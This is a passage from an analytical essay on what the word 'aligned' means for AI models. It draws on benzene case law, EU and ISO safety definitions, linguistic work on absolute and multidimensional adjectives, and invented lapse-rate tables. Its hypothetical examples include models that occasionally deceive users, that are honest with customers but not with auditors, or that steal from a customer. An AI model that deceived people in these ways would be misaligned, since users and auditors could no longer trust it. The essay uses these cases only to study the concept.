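Siu lets the standard for "clean" fall only a little below the top of the scale. A more permissive view drops that limit and treats "safe" and "aligned" like "long". A model is aligned if it passes a threshold that depends on what people use it for, how much harm a lapse would do and what the alternatives are. On this view, "It is aligned, but it sometimes deceives its users" can be strictly true, as long as the deceptions are rare enough for the purpose. The strongest support for this view comes from law and engineering, where people have had to write down how much risk a safe thing may carry.

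### Safety as acceptable risk

Benzene is an industrial chemical, and heavy exposure to it can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA had not found that exposure at ten parts per million had ever caused leukaemia. Its policy was to assume that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless proven otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980.

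The law allows OSHA to set standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice Stevens, with the support of four of the nine justices, reasoned that OSHA must therefore find that a workplace is unsafe before setting a standard, and that "'safe' is not the equivalent of 'risk-free.'" He pointed out that driving a car and breathing city air both carry some risk, but few people would call them unsafe. A workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a "significant risk of harm". If "safe" meant free of risk, and any exposure to benzene carried some risk, then nobody in the United States would have safe air, because everyone there breathes a little benzene.

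Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal might well be. He left OSHA to decide where the line falls within that millionfold range. An industry witness had estimated that exposures under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is close to the risk Stevens said might well be significant. He objected that OSHA had never decided whether this risk was significant, not that it was too small to matter.

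The decision is weaker evidence about the word "safe" than it looks. Part of the argument is about what Congress wanted, since the Senate changed "any" impairment of health to "material" impairment while considering the bill. The examples of driving and city air are about ordinary English, but they concern the word "unsafe". If some things are neither safe nor unsafe, as Rotstein and Winter's rule allows, a defender of the maximum can agree that driving is not unsafe and still deny that it is safe.

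European Union product law leaves no such gap, because *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines a dangerous product as any product that is not safe. A safe product is one that presents, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, no risk "or only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", provided that those risks are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. A kitchen knife can meet this definition even though it can cut fingers, because any knife that can cut food can do that. Under the regulation, the existence of a less risky product is no reason to consider a product dangerous. Two ladders can therefore both be legally safe although one is safer than the other. The two clean towels showed the same pattern, which is very hard to explain on the maximum view.

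Engineers use a similar definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The entry for *safety* in Electropedia (2023), an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, applies the same definition to systems that store electrical energy and adds that engineers should decide case by case which risks are intolerable. The definition lets context decide which risks a safe thing must be free from, even though "freedom from" suggests a maximum standard. *Safety aspects* also calls for committees to review the tolerable level when new technology makes further reductions affordable. A heater that was safe ten years ago may then be unsafe now even though it hasn't changed, much as a computer that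 was once fast is now slow.

The same guide also contains some evidence for the maximum view. It says that the general public often understands "safe" as protected from all hazards, and it calls this a misunderstanding. But if most people use an everyday word in a certain way, that is usually what it means, and the engineers have given it a special sense. The guide cites no survey, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this remark. Still, the remark suggests that a definition that works well for committees may not be the one a customer has in mind when a company tells her its product is safe.

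### What could set the threshold

Kennedy holds that to count as "long", a rod must stand out for its length among the rods in the comparison class. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argues that the comparison class alone cannot explain the standard. Her *Shifting Sands* (2000) analyses "expensive" as "costs significantly more than the norm", where our interests determine which differences are significant.

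In her example, a casting agent needs an actor to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, and turns a man away because he is not bald. The next day the agent is casting the role of Mikhail Gorbachev, who had some hair but little on top, and tells the same man that he looks the part because he is bald. The man has the same amount of hair on both days and the agent is comparing him with other men each time, but the agent's needs have changed.

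Graff Fara also separates the norm from the average. If an accident killed all the tall basketball players, the tallest survivor would not become tall for a basketball player, even though the average had dropped. Not every collection of things can serve as a comparison class. It sounds strange to call a computer "tall for a thing on my desk", even if it is the tallest thing there, because things on a desk are not a kind with a typical height. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot make a model "aligned for a language model" by testing it alongside four bad ones.

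A purpose can also set a threshold directly, by what it requires. Graff Fara imagines that Smith has some ground coffee. If he wants to make a drink, it seems absurd that one grain could make the difference between enough and not enough. If he wants to tip a finely calibrated balance with twenty coins on the other pan, one grain could easily make the difference. The same phrase, "enough for Smith's purposes", is therefore vague in the first case and exact in the second.

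This complicates one test for absolute adjectives, namely whether some ordinary context makes the word exact. Suppose an insurer covers only models that lapse in fewer than one task in 10,000. "Aligned enough for the insurer" is then exact, but its standard is well below the top of the scale, so a phrase can be exact without having an endpoint standard. The bare adjective may not become exact in this way, since "long" stays vague even for an engineer who needs a pole of an exact length.

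Whether a model counts as aligned can depend on whether a comparison class or a purpose sets the threshold. A comparison with rival models tends to make at least one of them count as aligned, because some members of a varied group usually stand out. But every existing model may fall short of what a demanding purpose requires.

### Comparing a model with others and with itself

In *Absolute and Relative Adjectives and their Comparison Classes* (2011), the linguists Sassoon and Toledo give every gradable adjective, including "full" and "clean", a comparison class. They build on Manfred Bierwisch's remark that some pupils can be tall only if others are short, while every pupil in a school could be industrious. Sassoon and Toledo ask whom we compare an industrious pupil with if we need not compare her with lazy ones.

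They answer that we compare her with herself. For "tall", the class contains other individuals. For "full", it contains the same cup at other times or in other normal circumstances, filled to different levels. If m(x) is again the degree to which x has the property, the three kinds of adjective work as follows:

- Relative, as in "The child is tall": m(x) is above a standard somewhere in the middle of the range for other children.
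- Maximum-standard, as in "The cup is full": m(x) is at least as high as m(y) for every normal version y of the same cup.
- Minimum-standard, as in "The shirt is dirty": m(x) is higher than m(y) for at least one normal version y of the same shirt.

The proposal explains why an absolute adjective can have different standards for different things. A kitchen knife can have more germs on it than a clean surgical instrument and still be clean, because people normally sterilise surgical instruments but seldom kitchen knives. A wine glass is full at about half its capacity, since waiters do not normally pour more, but a teacup filled to two thirds is not full. The proposal also explains why "This glass is full for a wine glass" is odd, since it compares the glass with other glasses, while "full for this restaurant" is fine, since it compares the restaurant with itself on other nights.

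"Completely" widens the class to include versions that people normally ignore, such as a living room without a grain of dust. People's tendency to ignore some versions also explains a contrast that a simple maximum standard does not explain. "The tank is full, but you can still top it off" sounds natural, while "The tank is empty, but there are still a few drops left" does not. Sassoon and Toledo suggest that people readily think of a tank with nothing in it but seldom of one filled to the brim.

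If "aligned" is like "tall", a model is aligned if it lapses much less than rival models typically do. If "aligned" is like "full", we should compare the model with other versions of itself, such as earlier stages of its training or the same model after further training. Suppose it deceives one user in a thousand. If its developer could have removed the deception by ordinary methods, the normal versions include one that never deceives, and the model falls short of it. If nobody knows how to remove the deception, that version is as irrelevant as the overfilled wine glass, and the model may count as aligned. Siu's objection about the clean pig applies here, since a poor model could be aligned merely because nobody can improve it.

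Sassoon and Toledo also allow an adjective to lose its maximum standard when the thing described has no natural maximum, as in "The ocean is full." Nobody can picture the ocean filled to its limit, so hearers use a standard somewhere in the middle. "Aligned" might behave similarly. A simple program that sorts invoices has a normal version that never departs from its instructions, so the strict standard can apply to it. If every version of a language model sometimes lapses, "aligned" might take a threshold when it describes language models. The kind of standard would then depend on the system as well as the word, and the maximum view would avoid Unger's conclusion that nothing meets the standard.

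### A zero in the middle of the scale

Some sharp standards are not at either end of a scale. Qing, in *Zero or minimum degree?* (2021), studies the word "profitable" with six imaginary companies:

| Company | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| A | −$100 million |
| B | −$10 million |
| C | $0 |
| D | $5,000 |
| E | $1 million |
| F | $1 billion |

D is profitable, because it made some profit. The standard is exact, as it is for "bent", and "slightly profitable" sounds normal. But the scale has no lowest degree, since a company can always lose more. Kennedy's account fails here, because it predicts that an adjective with an open scale has only a vague standard. Lassiter and Goodman's account also fails, because it puts the standard above the average. People can use zero as the standard even while believing that most companies make money.

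A defender of either account might say that the scale stops at zero. Qing considers two versions of this reply. If losses were not on the scale at all, "E was much more profitable than A" would make no sense, but it is plainly true. If every loss counted as zero, A would tie with C, and D would be only slightly more profitable than A, when the gap between D and A is actually more than $100 million.

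"Profitable" also has a relative reading. If D is an oil company, someone can say it was technically profitable but not profitable for an oil company. Qing concludes that the bare adjective is ambiguous, with one silent element that supplies the zero standard and another that supplies a threshold from context.

Treating "aligned" like "profitable" makes the standard too lenient. The scale would run from models that on balance work against their developers' goals, through zero, to models that on balance serve them. Lapses would count like expenses, and just as a company can have large expenses and still make a profit, a model could have many lapses and still be aligned. An assistant that helps nine customers and steals from the tenth would be aligned if the help was worth more than the theft. A critic could turn to the second reading and say that the assistant is technically aligned but not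 aligned for a bank clerk, but few people would accept that it is even technically aligned.

"Late" is a better comparison. Qing observes that its zero comes from an arrangement, such as the time two friends agreed to meet. A developer's written specification could set the zero for "aligned" in the same way. A model would be aligned if it met the specification and misaligned if it fell below it. The standard would be exact, but one aligned model could still be more aligned than another, just as two people can both be early and one earlier than the other. A single lapse would then make a model misaligned only if the specification allowed no lapses of that kind.

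It is hard to say which adjectives work this way. "Full" does not mean "not empty", "likely" does not mean "possible" and "expensive" does not mean "not free", although all three scales have a zero. Qing notes that adjectives with a zero standard often end in "-y", "-ful", "-able" or "-ed", as in "salty", "harmful", "profitable" and "striped". "Aligned" has one of these endings, but so does "closed", which does not have a zero standard. Qing leaves the problem open.

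### How AI researchers use degrees of alignment

People who work on AI often write as if alignment had a threshold. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He borrows a framework from economics in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. Delegation can fail because the agent has the wrong objective, because the principal cannot see what the agent is doing, or because several principals want different things. Crime-prediction software, for example, may suit a police force but harm the residents of a district that the police already patrol too heavily. LaCroix concludes that alignment is "always relative and always partial", and that complete alignment for everyone concerned is incoherent when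 a system is complex enough.

LaCroix's argument is about alignment itself, and it doesn't settle how the adjective "aligned" works. When he calls alignment relative, he means that a model is aligned with one person's goals and perhaps not with another's. A word can be relative in this sense and still have a maximum standard. A line is parallel only to some other line, but one degree of difference is enough to make "parallel" false. Alignment also comes in degrees, but so does straightness, and "straight" has a maximum standard. The word "enough" isn't evidence for a threshold set by context either, because a plank can be straight enough for a shelf without being straight.

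Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, ties the threshold to a particular job. Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, reports that each of the company's recent models was more aligned than the ones before. The evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike thinks people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and "sufficiently aligned" to be trusted with it, and that they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. The threshold depends partly on a comparison with people, since Leike wants a model that researchers would trust more than themselves. But Leike ends the essay by insisting that what counts is that the models are "actually aligned", without "sufficiently", and leaves it unclear whether the two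 phrases set the same standard.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that models are becoming more aligned but thinks the threshold is rising faster. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that the improvement does not match the higher stakes of more capable models, and that models are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. He rejects the suggestion that current alignment is "good enough" for an automated alignment researcher to take over the work. Leike and Barak can therefore agree that this year's model is better aligned than last year's while disagreeing about whether AI can take over the rest of the problem. If the threshold for "aligned" rises with the stakes, models can improve every year and still fall further below it.

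Other researchers dislike this way of talking. OpenAI was already using "aligned" for the behaviour of its models in a 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code, and other companies did the same. Some people in the field complained at the time that this would certainly cause confusion. The threshold view can explain why. A company may mean that its chatbot follows instructions better than the last one, while a reader who worries about much more powerful systems takes it to mean that the company knows how to make those safe. On the threshold view, both are using the word correctly but with different standards, and the sentence doesn't show which standard is meant. On the maximum view, the company's claim is false or loose.

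### Five models and two jobs

The standard can differ widely between jobs, as these invented figures show. An office that uses a model to draft emails, which a person reads before sending, will accept up to 100 lapses in 10,000 tasks. A hospital that uses a model to approve 50,000 prescriptions a year, with no human check, will accept one lapse every two years, which is 0.1 in 10,000.

| Model | Lapses in 10,000 tasks | Aligned for a language model? | Aligned enough for emails? | Aligned enough for prescriptions? |
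|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 400 | no | no | no |
| Birch | 120 | no | no | no |
| Cedar | 90 | no | yes | no |
| Elm | 80 | no | yes | no |
| Fir | 5 | yes | yes | no |

Suppose about 100 lapses is typical for language models. Fir has notably fewer, so it is aligned for a language model. In the hospital it would lapse about 25 times a year, fifty times as often as the hospital can accept. A speaker can therefore say without contradiction that Fir is aligned for a language model but not aligned enough to approve prescriptions. On the maximum view, none of the five is aligned, whichever job it does.

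The figures also show why the average would be a poor standard. The five models average 139 lapses, so four of them, including Birch, are better than average. If Ash's developer withdrew it, the average would drop to about 74, and Birch, Cedar and Elm would become worse than average without having changed. Graff Fara avoids this result by distinguishing the norm from the average.

The example can also illustrate Barak's point about stakes. Suppose Fir's successor lapses once in 10,000 tasks, and a national health service uses it for five million prescriptions a year, with the same tolerance of one lapse every two years. The successor is five times as reliable as Fir, but it lapses 500 times a year, a thousand times as often as the service can accept.

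### The objection that developers can choose the threshold

If the threshold can move, Birch's developer may be tempted to set it at 125 lapses and announce that Birch is aligned. If every developer can do this for its own model, the word "aligned" seems to be of very little use to customers.

Safety law deals with this by taking the decision away from the seller. Stevens made OSHA, not employers, responsible for determining in the first instance which risks are significant. In the European Union, authorities presume that a product is safe if it meets the relevant published standards, but they can still act if they have evidence that it is dangerous. A manufacturer also cannot lower the standard by naming an undemanding purpose, because the product must be safe in any reasonably foreseeable use. By that rule, if hospitals are likely to use Birch, it would have to be safe for that use even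 if its seller calls it an email assistant.

The benzene case also shows a weakness in this answer. OSHA's policy had required industry to prove that a level of exposure was safe, but Stevens held that OSHA had to show that the risk was significant. When the facts are uncertain, the same threshold can therefore give different results depending on who has to prove what. A model whose lapse rate nobody has measured could fail under OSHA's rule and pass under Stevens's.

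Ordinary conversation has no regulator, but Graff Fara lists several limits on the standard a speaker can use. Any standard must include the clear cases and exclude the clear non-cases. Anything at least as tall as a tall thing is also tall. And if two things are obviously similar, a speaker cannot put the line between them. If two men in an airport are almost the same height, I may be able to call both tall or both not tall, but I can't say that one is tall and the other isn't. Birch's developer therefore cannot call Birch aligned and say that a rival with 121 lapses is not. The developer still has a good deal of room between the clear cases, and Graff Fara accepts that in many cases the choice is largely up to the speaker.

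Whether such a claim is true can then depend on whose interests count. Suppose the hospital asks whether Birch is aligned and the developer, thinking of emails, says yes. If the speaker's interests set the standard, the answer may be true but misleading. If the purpose the two are discussing sets it, the answer is false, because they are discussing prescriptions. The second version of the view is much harder to abuse, and it fits how people use "long enough" and "warm enough" when they plan something together.

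The maximum view is also partly open to the objection, since a developer can round the lapse rate to a coarser unit or decide not to count some deceptions as lapses. But a critic can then insist on the exact meaning, whereas with a threshold she has to argue that the purpose requires a better model, and she may lose that argument.

The ISO/IEC guide recommends naming the objective instead of using the word "safe", because people are likely to hear "safe" as a promise that there is no risk. For example, "safe floor-covering" becomes "slip resistant floor-covering". Fir's developer would similarly report the model's lapse rate, the tasks on which it measured that rate and what it counted as a lapse. A hospital could compare those figures with its own requirement without first agreeing with the developer about what "aligned" means.

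## The view that there are many scales

The lapse rates of Fir and the other invented models combine lapses of every kind. But developers usually want several things from a model, such as honesty, obedience to instructions, and restraint, meaning doing no more than the task calls for. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It can also do well on one of them only in some situations, for instance by being honest with customers but not with auditors. If "aligned" covers all of this, we need to ask how many of these properties a model must have, and in how many situations, as well as whether the standard is a maximum or a threshold.

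### Healthy in every respect, sick in one

An adjective is multidimensional if it depends on several properties at once. "Healthy" is the usual example, since a person can be healthy with respect to blood pressure but not with respect to cholesterol. Sassoon, in *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, proposes that the meanings of such adjectives contain a hidden "every" or "some":

- Healthy: for every relevant dimension D, x is healthy with respect to D.
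- Sick: for at least one relevant dimension D, x is not healthy with respect to D.

The second formula is the negation of the first. Sassoon argues that positive adjectives such as "clean" and "safe" tend to work like "healthy", and their negative opposites like "sick". Other adjectives vary with context. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) gives "intelligent" as Sassoon's example of an adjective that requires a number of dimensions set by context. Even "healthy" can mean only "healthy in most respects".

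Something can be safe in every respect without being as safe as possible. Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives* gives the example of a neighbourhood where robberies happen, but so rarely that it counts as safe with respect to robbery. If it is also safe in all other respects, it is safe in every respect. The standard for the number of respects is then a maximum, while the standard within each respect can be a threshold. This would explain why people can say that two treatments are both safe but one is safer. Both pass in every respect, and one passes by a wider margin.

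If "aligned" works like this, an aligned model must be honest, obedient and restrained, but each property can have its own kind of standard. Honesty might rule out even one deception, while obedience might allow an occasional misread instruction. The kind of lapse would then determine whether a single one makes "This model is aligned" false. We would still have to ask whether each property works like "straight" or like "long".

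### Clean toys and sick pupils

A hidden "every" or "some" can also range over the members of a group. A group of toys counts as clean only if every toy is clean, but it counts as dirty if any toy is dirty. Yoon (1996), in *Total and Partial Predicates and the Weak and Strong Interpretations*, finds the same contrast in more complicated sentences. Suppose a boy plays in the mud with ten baseball cards in his pockets and soils one. He counts towards "Most boys who had a baseball card in their pockets soiled it", but not towards "Most boys who had a baseball card in their pockets kept it clean".

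Yoon attributes the weak reading of words like "dirty" and "sick" to people's reluctance to be more specific than necessary. A mother of four who has two feverish children will tell her boss, "My children are sick." But if one pupil in a class of twenty is sick, nobody would say that the students are sick, so Yoon describes a strong tendency rather than a strict rule. Similarly, one deceptive answer in a million hardly makes it true that a model's answers are deceptive. It does not follow that the model's answers are honest, because that would require every answer to be honest.

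Context determines which illnesses count, just as it determines what counts as dirt on a cloth. If a friend with a parent in hospital asked whether your parents were healthy, you would normally say yes even if your mother had a cold. A basketball player with a twisted ankle would say no if asked whether he is healthy enough to play.

The two kinds of "every" can combine, as when "clean" means that every part of a table is free of every kind of dirt. If "aligned" works this way, a model must have every required property in every situation, and its chance of passing depends on the number of checks. Suppose testers check five properties in 200 situations each, making 1,000 checks, and a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each one. If the checks are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of passing them all. Testing the same model on a sixth property in the same way cuts this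 to about 30 per cent.

### The "except for" test

Linguists can detect a hidden "every" by adding an exception. "Everyone is dancing, except for Bill" is fine, but "Someone is dancing, except for Bill" is not, because an exception needs a general claim. Likewise, "healthy except for high blood pressure" makes sense, but "sick except for normal blood pressure" does not. Negation reverses the pattern. "Not sick, except for the flu" is acceptable because "not sick" means free of every sickness.

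Rotstein and Winter point out that some adjectives of the "sick" type do allow exceptions, but that different conclusions follow. If a road is dangerous except for a safe straight part at its end, it follows that the road is not safe. But if a road is safe except for some very dangerous curves, it may still be dangerous, because a few bad curves can make a whole road dangerous.

Sassoon tested 18 pairs of opposites by asking people recruited online to rate how natural short sentences sounded, from 1 to 7. Twenty-five people rated each sentence, and each adjective appeared with three different exceptions. The averages for three of the pairs were:

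| Adjective | Alone | With "except" | After "not" | After "not", with "except" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 6.73 | 6.62 | 5.96 | 1.59 |
| dirty | 6.67 | 3.23 | 5.71 | 5.59 |
| healthy | 5.96 | 5.57 | 5.46 | 2.51 |
| sick | 6.00 | 2.20 | 4.20 | 2.23 |
| safe | 6.23 | 3.79 | 5.96 | 2.41 |
| dangerous | 5.08 | 2.07 | 3.56 | 3.28 |

"Clean" and "dirty" behave almost exactly as the theory predicts. "Safe" leans the same way as "clean", since adding an exception lowers the rating of "not safe" more than that of "safe", but the rating of "safe" still falls by more than two points. The ratings for "safe except" also varied widely, so some of the exceptions may have sounded awkward. Across all 18 pairs, exceptions lowered the average rating from 6.20 to 5.34 for positive adjectives and from 5.66 to 3.90 for negative ones, though "similar" and "excellent" clearly went against the trend. An earlier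 study of 1,300 examples from a collection of American English found the same general pattern in eight pairs.

The test detects a hidden "every" but not what the "every" ranges over. Sassoon notes that a classroom can be full except for one chair, although "full" does not have several dimensions in the way "healthy" does. Similarly, an exception to "safe" may be a place or a time rather than a kind of danger.

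### Two patients

In a second experiment, Sassoon asked whether people judge health by an average. Four groups of 25 people read about two patients who had each taken three medical tests. Dan had the best possible result in two tests but fell outside the normal range in the third. Sam was barely within the normal range in all three. Sassoon told participants in the instructions that Dan's average was higher.

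Among participants who had to justify their answers, 94 per cent said that Sam was healthy, 64 per cent said that Dan was not, and only 18 per cent said that Dan was healthier than Sam. Most of them therefore cared more about whether each patient passed every test than about the average. But about a third called Dan healthy, as if being healthy in most respects was enough. Among those who did not have to justify their answers, about half called him healthy.

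Responses also depended on the kind of test. When the tests were for pneumonia, flu and chickenpox, 69 per cent of participants said that Dan was not healthy, compared with 43 per cent when they were for blood pressure, cholesterol and sugar. The same person may therefore require good results on every dimension in one list but only on most dimensions in another, so it is risky to apply these findings to "aligned".

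### Why the ordinary tests become unreliable

The usual tests for an endpoint standard assume that an adjective has a single scale. "This fruit looks familiar, but that one looks more familiar" makes sense, so by those tests "familiar" does not have a maximum standard. But Sassoon found that in real examples "familiar" often took exceptions, which suggests that it means "familiar in every respect". Both results can be right, because a fruit can be somewhat familiar in its shape, colour and taste, and so in every respect, while another is more familiar in each of them. However, the evidence is not entirely consistent, because "familiar" leaned neither way in the ratings.

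In Sassoon's examples, the adjectives that most often took exceptions also tended to be modified with "perfectly", whether or not they had a maximum standard by the ordinary tests. "Perfectly safe" may therefore mean "safe in every respect" rather than "with zero danger". If "completely" works the same way, "completely safe" is weaker evidence that the scale of safety has a top than Kennedy and McNally took it to be.

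Sassoon also reports that speakers disagree about whether "This is safe, but that is even safer" is a contradiction. Some may be thinking of safety in most respects, or of safety from one danger such as robbery. Comparatives are ambiguous too. "Ann is more successful than Bill" can mean that she is more successful in one important respect, that she is more successful in most respects, or that she is successful in more respects than he is. "More aligned" could have the same three meanings.

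### One model, five scores

Suppose testers score two models, Hazel and Larch, on five properties. Each score is the percentage of tests the model passed, and the pass mark for each property is 90.

| Property | Hazel | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 84 | 95 |
| Obedience | 97 | 88 |
| Restraint | 92 | 93 |
| Keeping secrets | 95 | 91 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 96 | 90 |

If an aligned model must pass on every property, Hazel is not aligned, because it fails on honesty. If it must pass on most of them, Hazel is aligned, because it passes on four. With a weighted sum, the answer depends on the weights. If the weights are equal, Hazel's total is 92.8, which is above 90, so it passes. If honesty has 60 per cent of the weight and the other properties have 10 per cent each, the total is 0.6 × 84 + 0.1 × (97 + 92 + 95 + 96) = 88.4, so it fails.

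The weights also determine which model is more aligned. With equal weights, Larch scores 91.4, so Hazel is ahead. With 60 per cent of the weight on honesty, Larch scores 93.2 and is well ahead. If the other four properties share the remaining weight equally, the two models tie when honesty gets about 29 per cent of the weight. People who agree on all ten scores can therefore disagree about which model is more aligned.

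Adding up scores also lets strengths make up for a serious weakness. A model that scores 100 on four properties and zero on honesty still averages 80. Sassoon suggests that multiplying the scores works better for "healthy", because a life-threatening disease makes a person unhealthy however well the rest of the body works. Multiplying this model's scores gives zero. A developer who thinks obedience can never make up for constant lying has a reason to multiply, or to require a pass on every property.

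### Combining the dimensions into one ranking

D'Ambrosio and Hedden compare the problem of combining dimensions with the problem of combining votes. Each dimension ranks the models, much as a voter ranks candidates, and we want a rule that turns these rankings into one overall ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some reasonable requirements on such a rule conflict. Applied to models, they are:

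- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- If one model is ahead of another on every dimension, it is ahead overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two do on each dimension, and not on any third model.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

If there are at least three models, and we know only their order on each dimension, no rule can meet all four requirements and always produce a complete and consistent ranking. Majority voting, for example, can produce an inconsistent one. Suppose the order is A, B, C for honesty, B, C, A for obedience and C, A, B for restraint. A beats B on two dimensions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so each model counts as more aligned than one of the others and less aligned than the other.

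One way out is to use more information than the order alone. If we can compare the size of a gain in honesty with that of a gain in restraint, a weighted sum meets all the requirements. But someone must still choose the weights, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that context often leaves several choices open. On their account, a comparison is definitely true if it is true under every way of combining the dimensions that the context allows. For example, Hazel is definitely more aligned than Larch if the context allows honesty between 15 and 25 per cent of the weight, but there is no definite answer if it allows between 20 and 40 per cent.

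This makes the comparative itself vague. When there is only one dimension, such as the length of a rod, a difference in degree settles the comparison. D'Ambrosio and Hedden imagine Bill, who has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, and a row of possible versions of Suzy. Every Suzy has somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill, but each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but there is no clear point in the row where the change happens.

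People can disagree about weights even when the property is physical. In *The Semantics of Gradability, Vagueness, and Scale Structure*, Castroviejo, McNally and Sassoon describe Stephanie Solt's example of two people who look at photographs of roads and disagree about which is bumpier. One gives more weight to the number of bumps and the other to their size.

Different dimensions may also need different kinds of measurement. A tester might measure obedience as a percentage but only be able to rank deceptions from least to most serious. Such mixtures lead to further impossibility results. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel argue that the impossibility depends on too restrictive an idea of measurement, and that a more flexible one leaves many ways of combining the dimensions.

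### Comparisons that need no weights

Many comparisons do not require a complete ranking. Suppose Larch's developer trains it further and its scores rise to 96, 89, 94, 92 and 91. The new version is better on all five properties, so it is more aligned than the old one however we weight them. Jan Leike's claim that each of Anthropic's recent models was more aligned than the ones before would also hold under any weighting if each model had improved on every property. If some properties had got worse, the claim would depend on the weights.

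The same example shows a problem with counting dimensions. Both versions of Larch pass on four properties, so a rule that counts only passes makes them equally aligned. D'Ambrosio and Hedden raise this objection to Sassoon's account of comparatives. Counting passes is a poor way to decide which of two models is more aligned, though it may be a good way to decide whether a model is aligned.

Under the most cautious rule, one model is at least as aligned as another only if it does at least as well on every dimension. This gives a partial ranking, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that it leaves far too many pairs unranked. If one model scores 100 on everything except honesty, where it scores 83, we cannot call it more aligned than Hazel under this rule, because Hazel scores 84 on honesty. Allowing a limited range of weights solves this, since the first model scores higher overall unless honesty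 has more than 80 per cent of the weight.

Some pairs of models will still have no definite order. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are inclined to attribute this to vagueness, so that one model is at least as aligned as the other but it is unsettled which. Others would say that neither is at least as aligned as the other. *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives* notes that philosophers often take this second view of "better", and that having a comparative does not prove that an adjective has a scale. Either way, someone choosing between Hazel and Larch has to decide how much honesty matters to her.

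She may not need to decide this to judge whether either model is aligned. It is easy to say which of two rods is longer and hard to say which rods are long, but when an adjective has several dimensions, the comparison can be the harder judgment. If an aligned model must pass on all five properties, neither Hazel nor Larch is aligned, however the properties are weighted.

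## Experiments on whether the two kinds of adjective differ

The strictest view of "aligned" requires that some adjectives have fixed standards. But "full" and "straight" might be relative adjectives, like "tall", whose standards vary less between contexts. In that case "aligned" would have no fixed standard either, and the word's meaning alone could never rule out calling a model with one lapse "aligned". Linguists first drew the distinction between absolute and relative adjectives mostly from their own judgments about sentences, and several groups have since tested it on other people.

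### Asking for the full one

In *Meaning and Context in Children's Understanding of Gradable Adjectives*, Syrett, Kennedy and Lidz (2009) introduced a puppet who was learning to ask for things to 30 children aged three to five. Each child saw two objects, and the puppet asked for one, saying, for example, "Please give me the long one." The child could hand it over or explain why that was impossible. Twenty-four university students did the same task with an experimenter instead of a puppet.

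If "long" is relative and "full" is absolute, people should accept "the long one" even when both rods are short, but reject "the full one" when neither jar is full. They should also reject "the spotted one" when both discs have spots, because both fit the description. The table gives the percentage of each group who handed over the object with more of the property.

| Request | Objects in view | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Adults |
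|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the long one | two short rods | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| the big one | two small blocks | 90 | 90 | 100 | 96 |
| the spotted one | two spotted discs | 20 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| the full one | two partly filled jars | 60 | 70 | 70 | 12 |

The adults behaved as the theory predicts, and so did the children except with "full". The children were not simply hearing "the full one" as "the fuller one", since they did not also hand over the more spotted disc. They also seemed to know what "full" means. Eighteen of them had done a separate task in which none called the fuller jar full, yet 11 of those 18 gave it to the puppet.

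The order of the objects made a large difference. All 15 children who saw the two partly filled jars before seeing a full one handed over the fuller jar, but only five of the 15 who had already seen a full jar did so. A recent request for "the long one" might have led the children to treat "full" as relative, so Syrett and colleagues moved that request later and tested 17 more children. Fourteen of them still handed over the fuller jar. Three of ten adults also did so, and those three said afterwards, without being asked, that they had made a mistake.

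Syrett and colleagues think the children were tolerating loose talk. On their account, a child notices that neither jar is full, works out which is closer to full and decides to help the puppet anyway. This should take longer than shifting the standard for "big", and videos of the sessions suggest it did. The children took about 1.2 seconds between looking at the fuller jar and touching it, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 seconds for a jar that was full or for the bigger of two blocks. A further experiment with "straight" and "bumpy" gave similar results. The delay with "straight" was again about twice as long as with the other objects, though that figure comes from only seven children.

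This is good evidence for two classes of adjective, because the same people in the same task treated "long" and "full" differently. It is weaker evidence that the standard for "full" is the very top of the scale. Syrett and colleagues suspect that adults would also have handed over the fuller jar if it had been closer to full. The results therefore also fit Siu's view that context can lower the standard for such words, but only a little.

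### Judging "slightly clean"

In *Scale structure*, Frazier, Clifton and Stolterfoht compared the two kinds of absolute adjective. They asked 60 students to decide as quickly as possible whether sentences such as "I would say that this table is slightly clean" were acceptable. Adding "slightly" or "a little" reduced acceptability more for sentences with "clean" and other maximum-standard adjectives than for sentences with opposites such as "dirty". Linguists usually judge such sentences side by side, which can exaggerate a contrast, but no student saw both the "clean" and the "dirty" version of a sentence. The effect held across the 16 sets of sentences, so it did not depend on one or two odd words.

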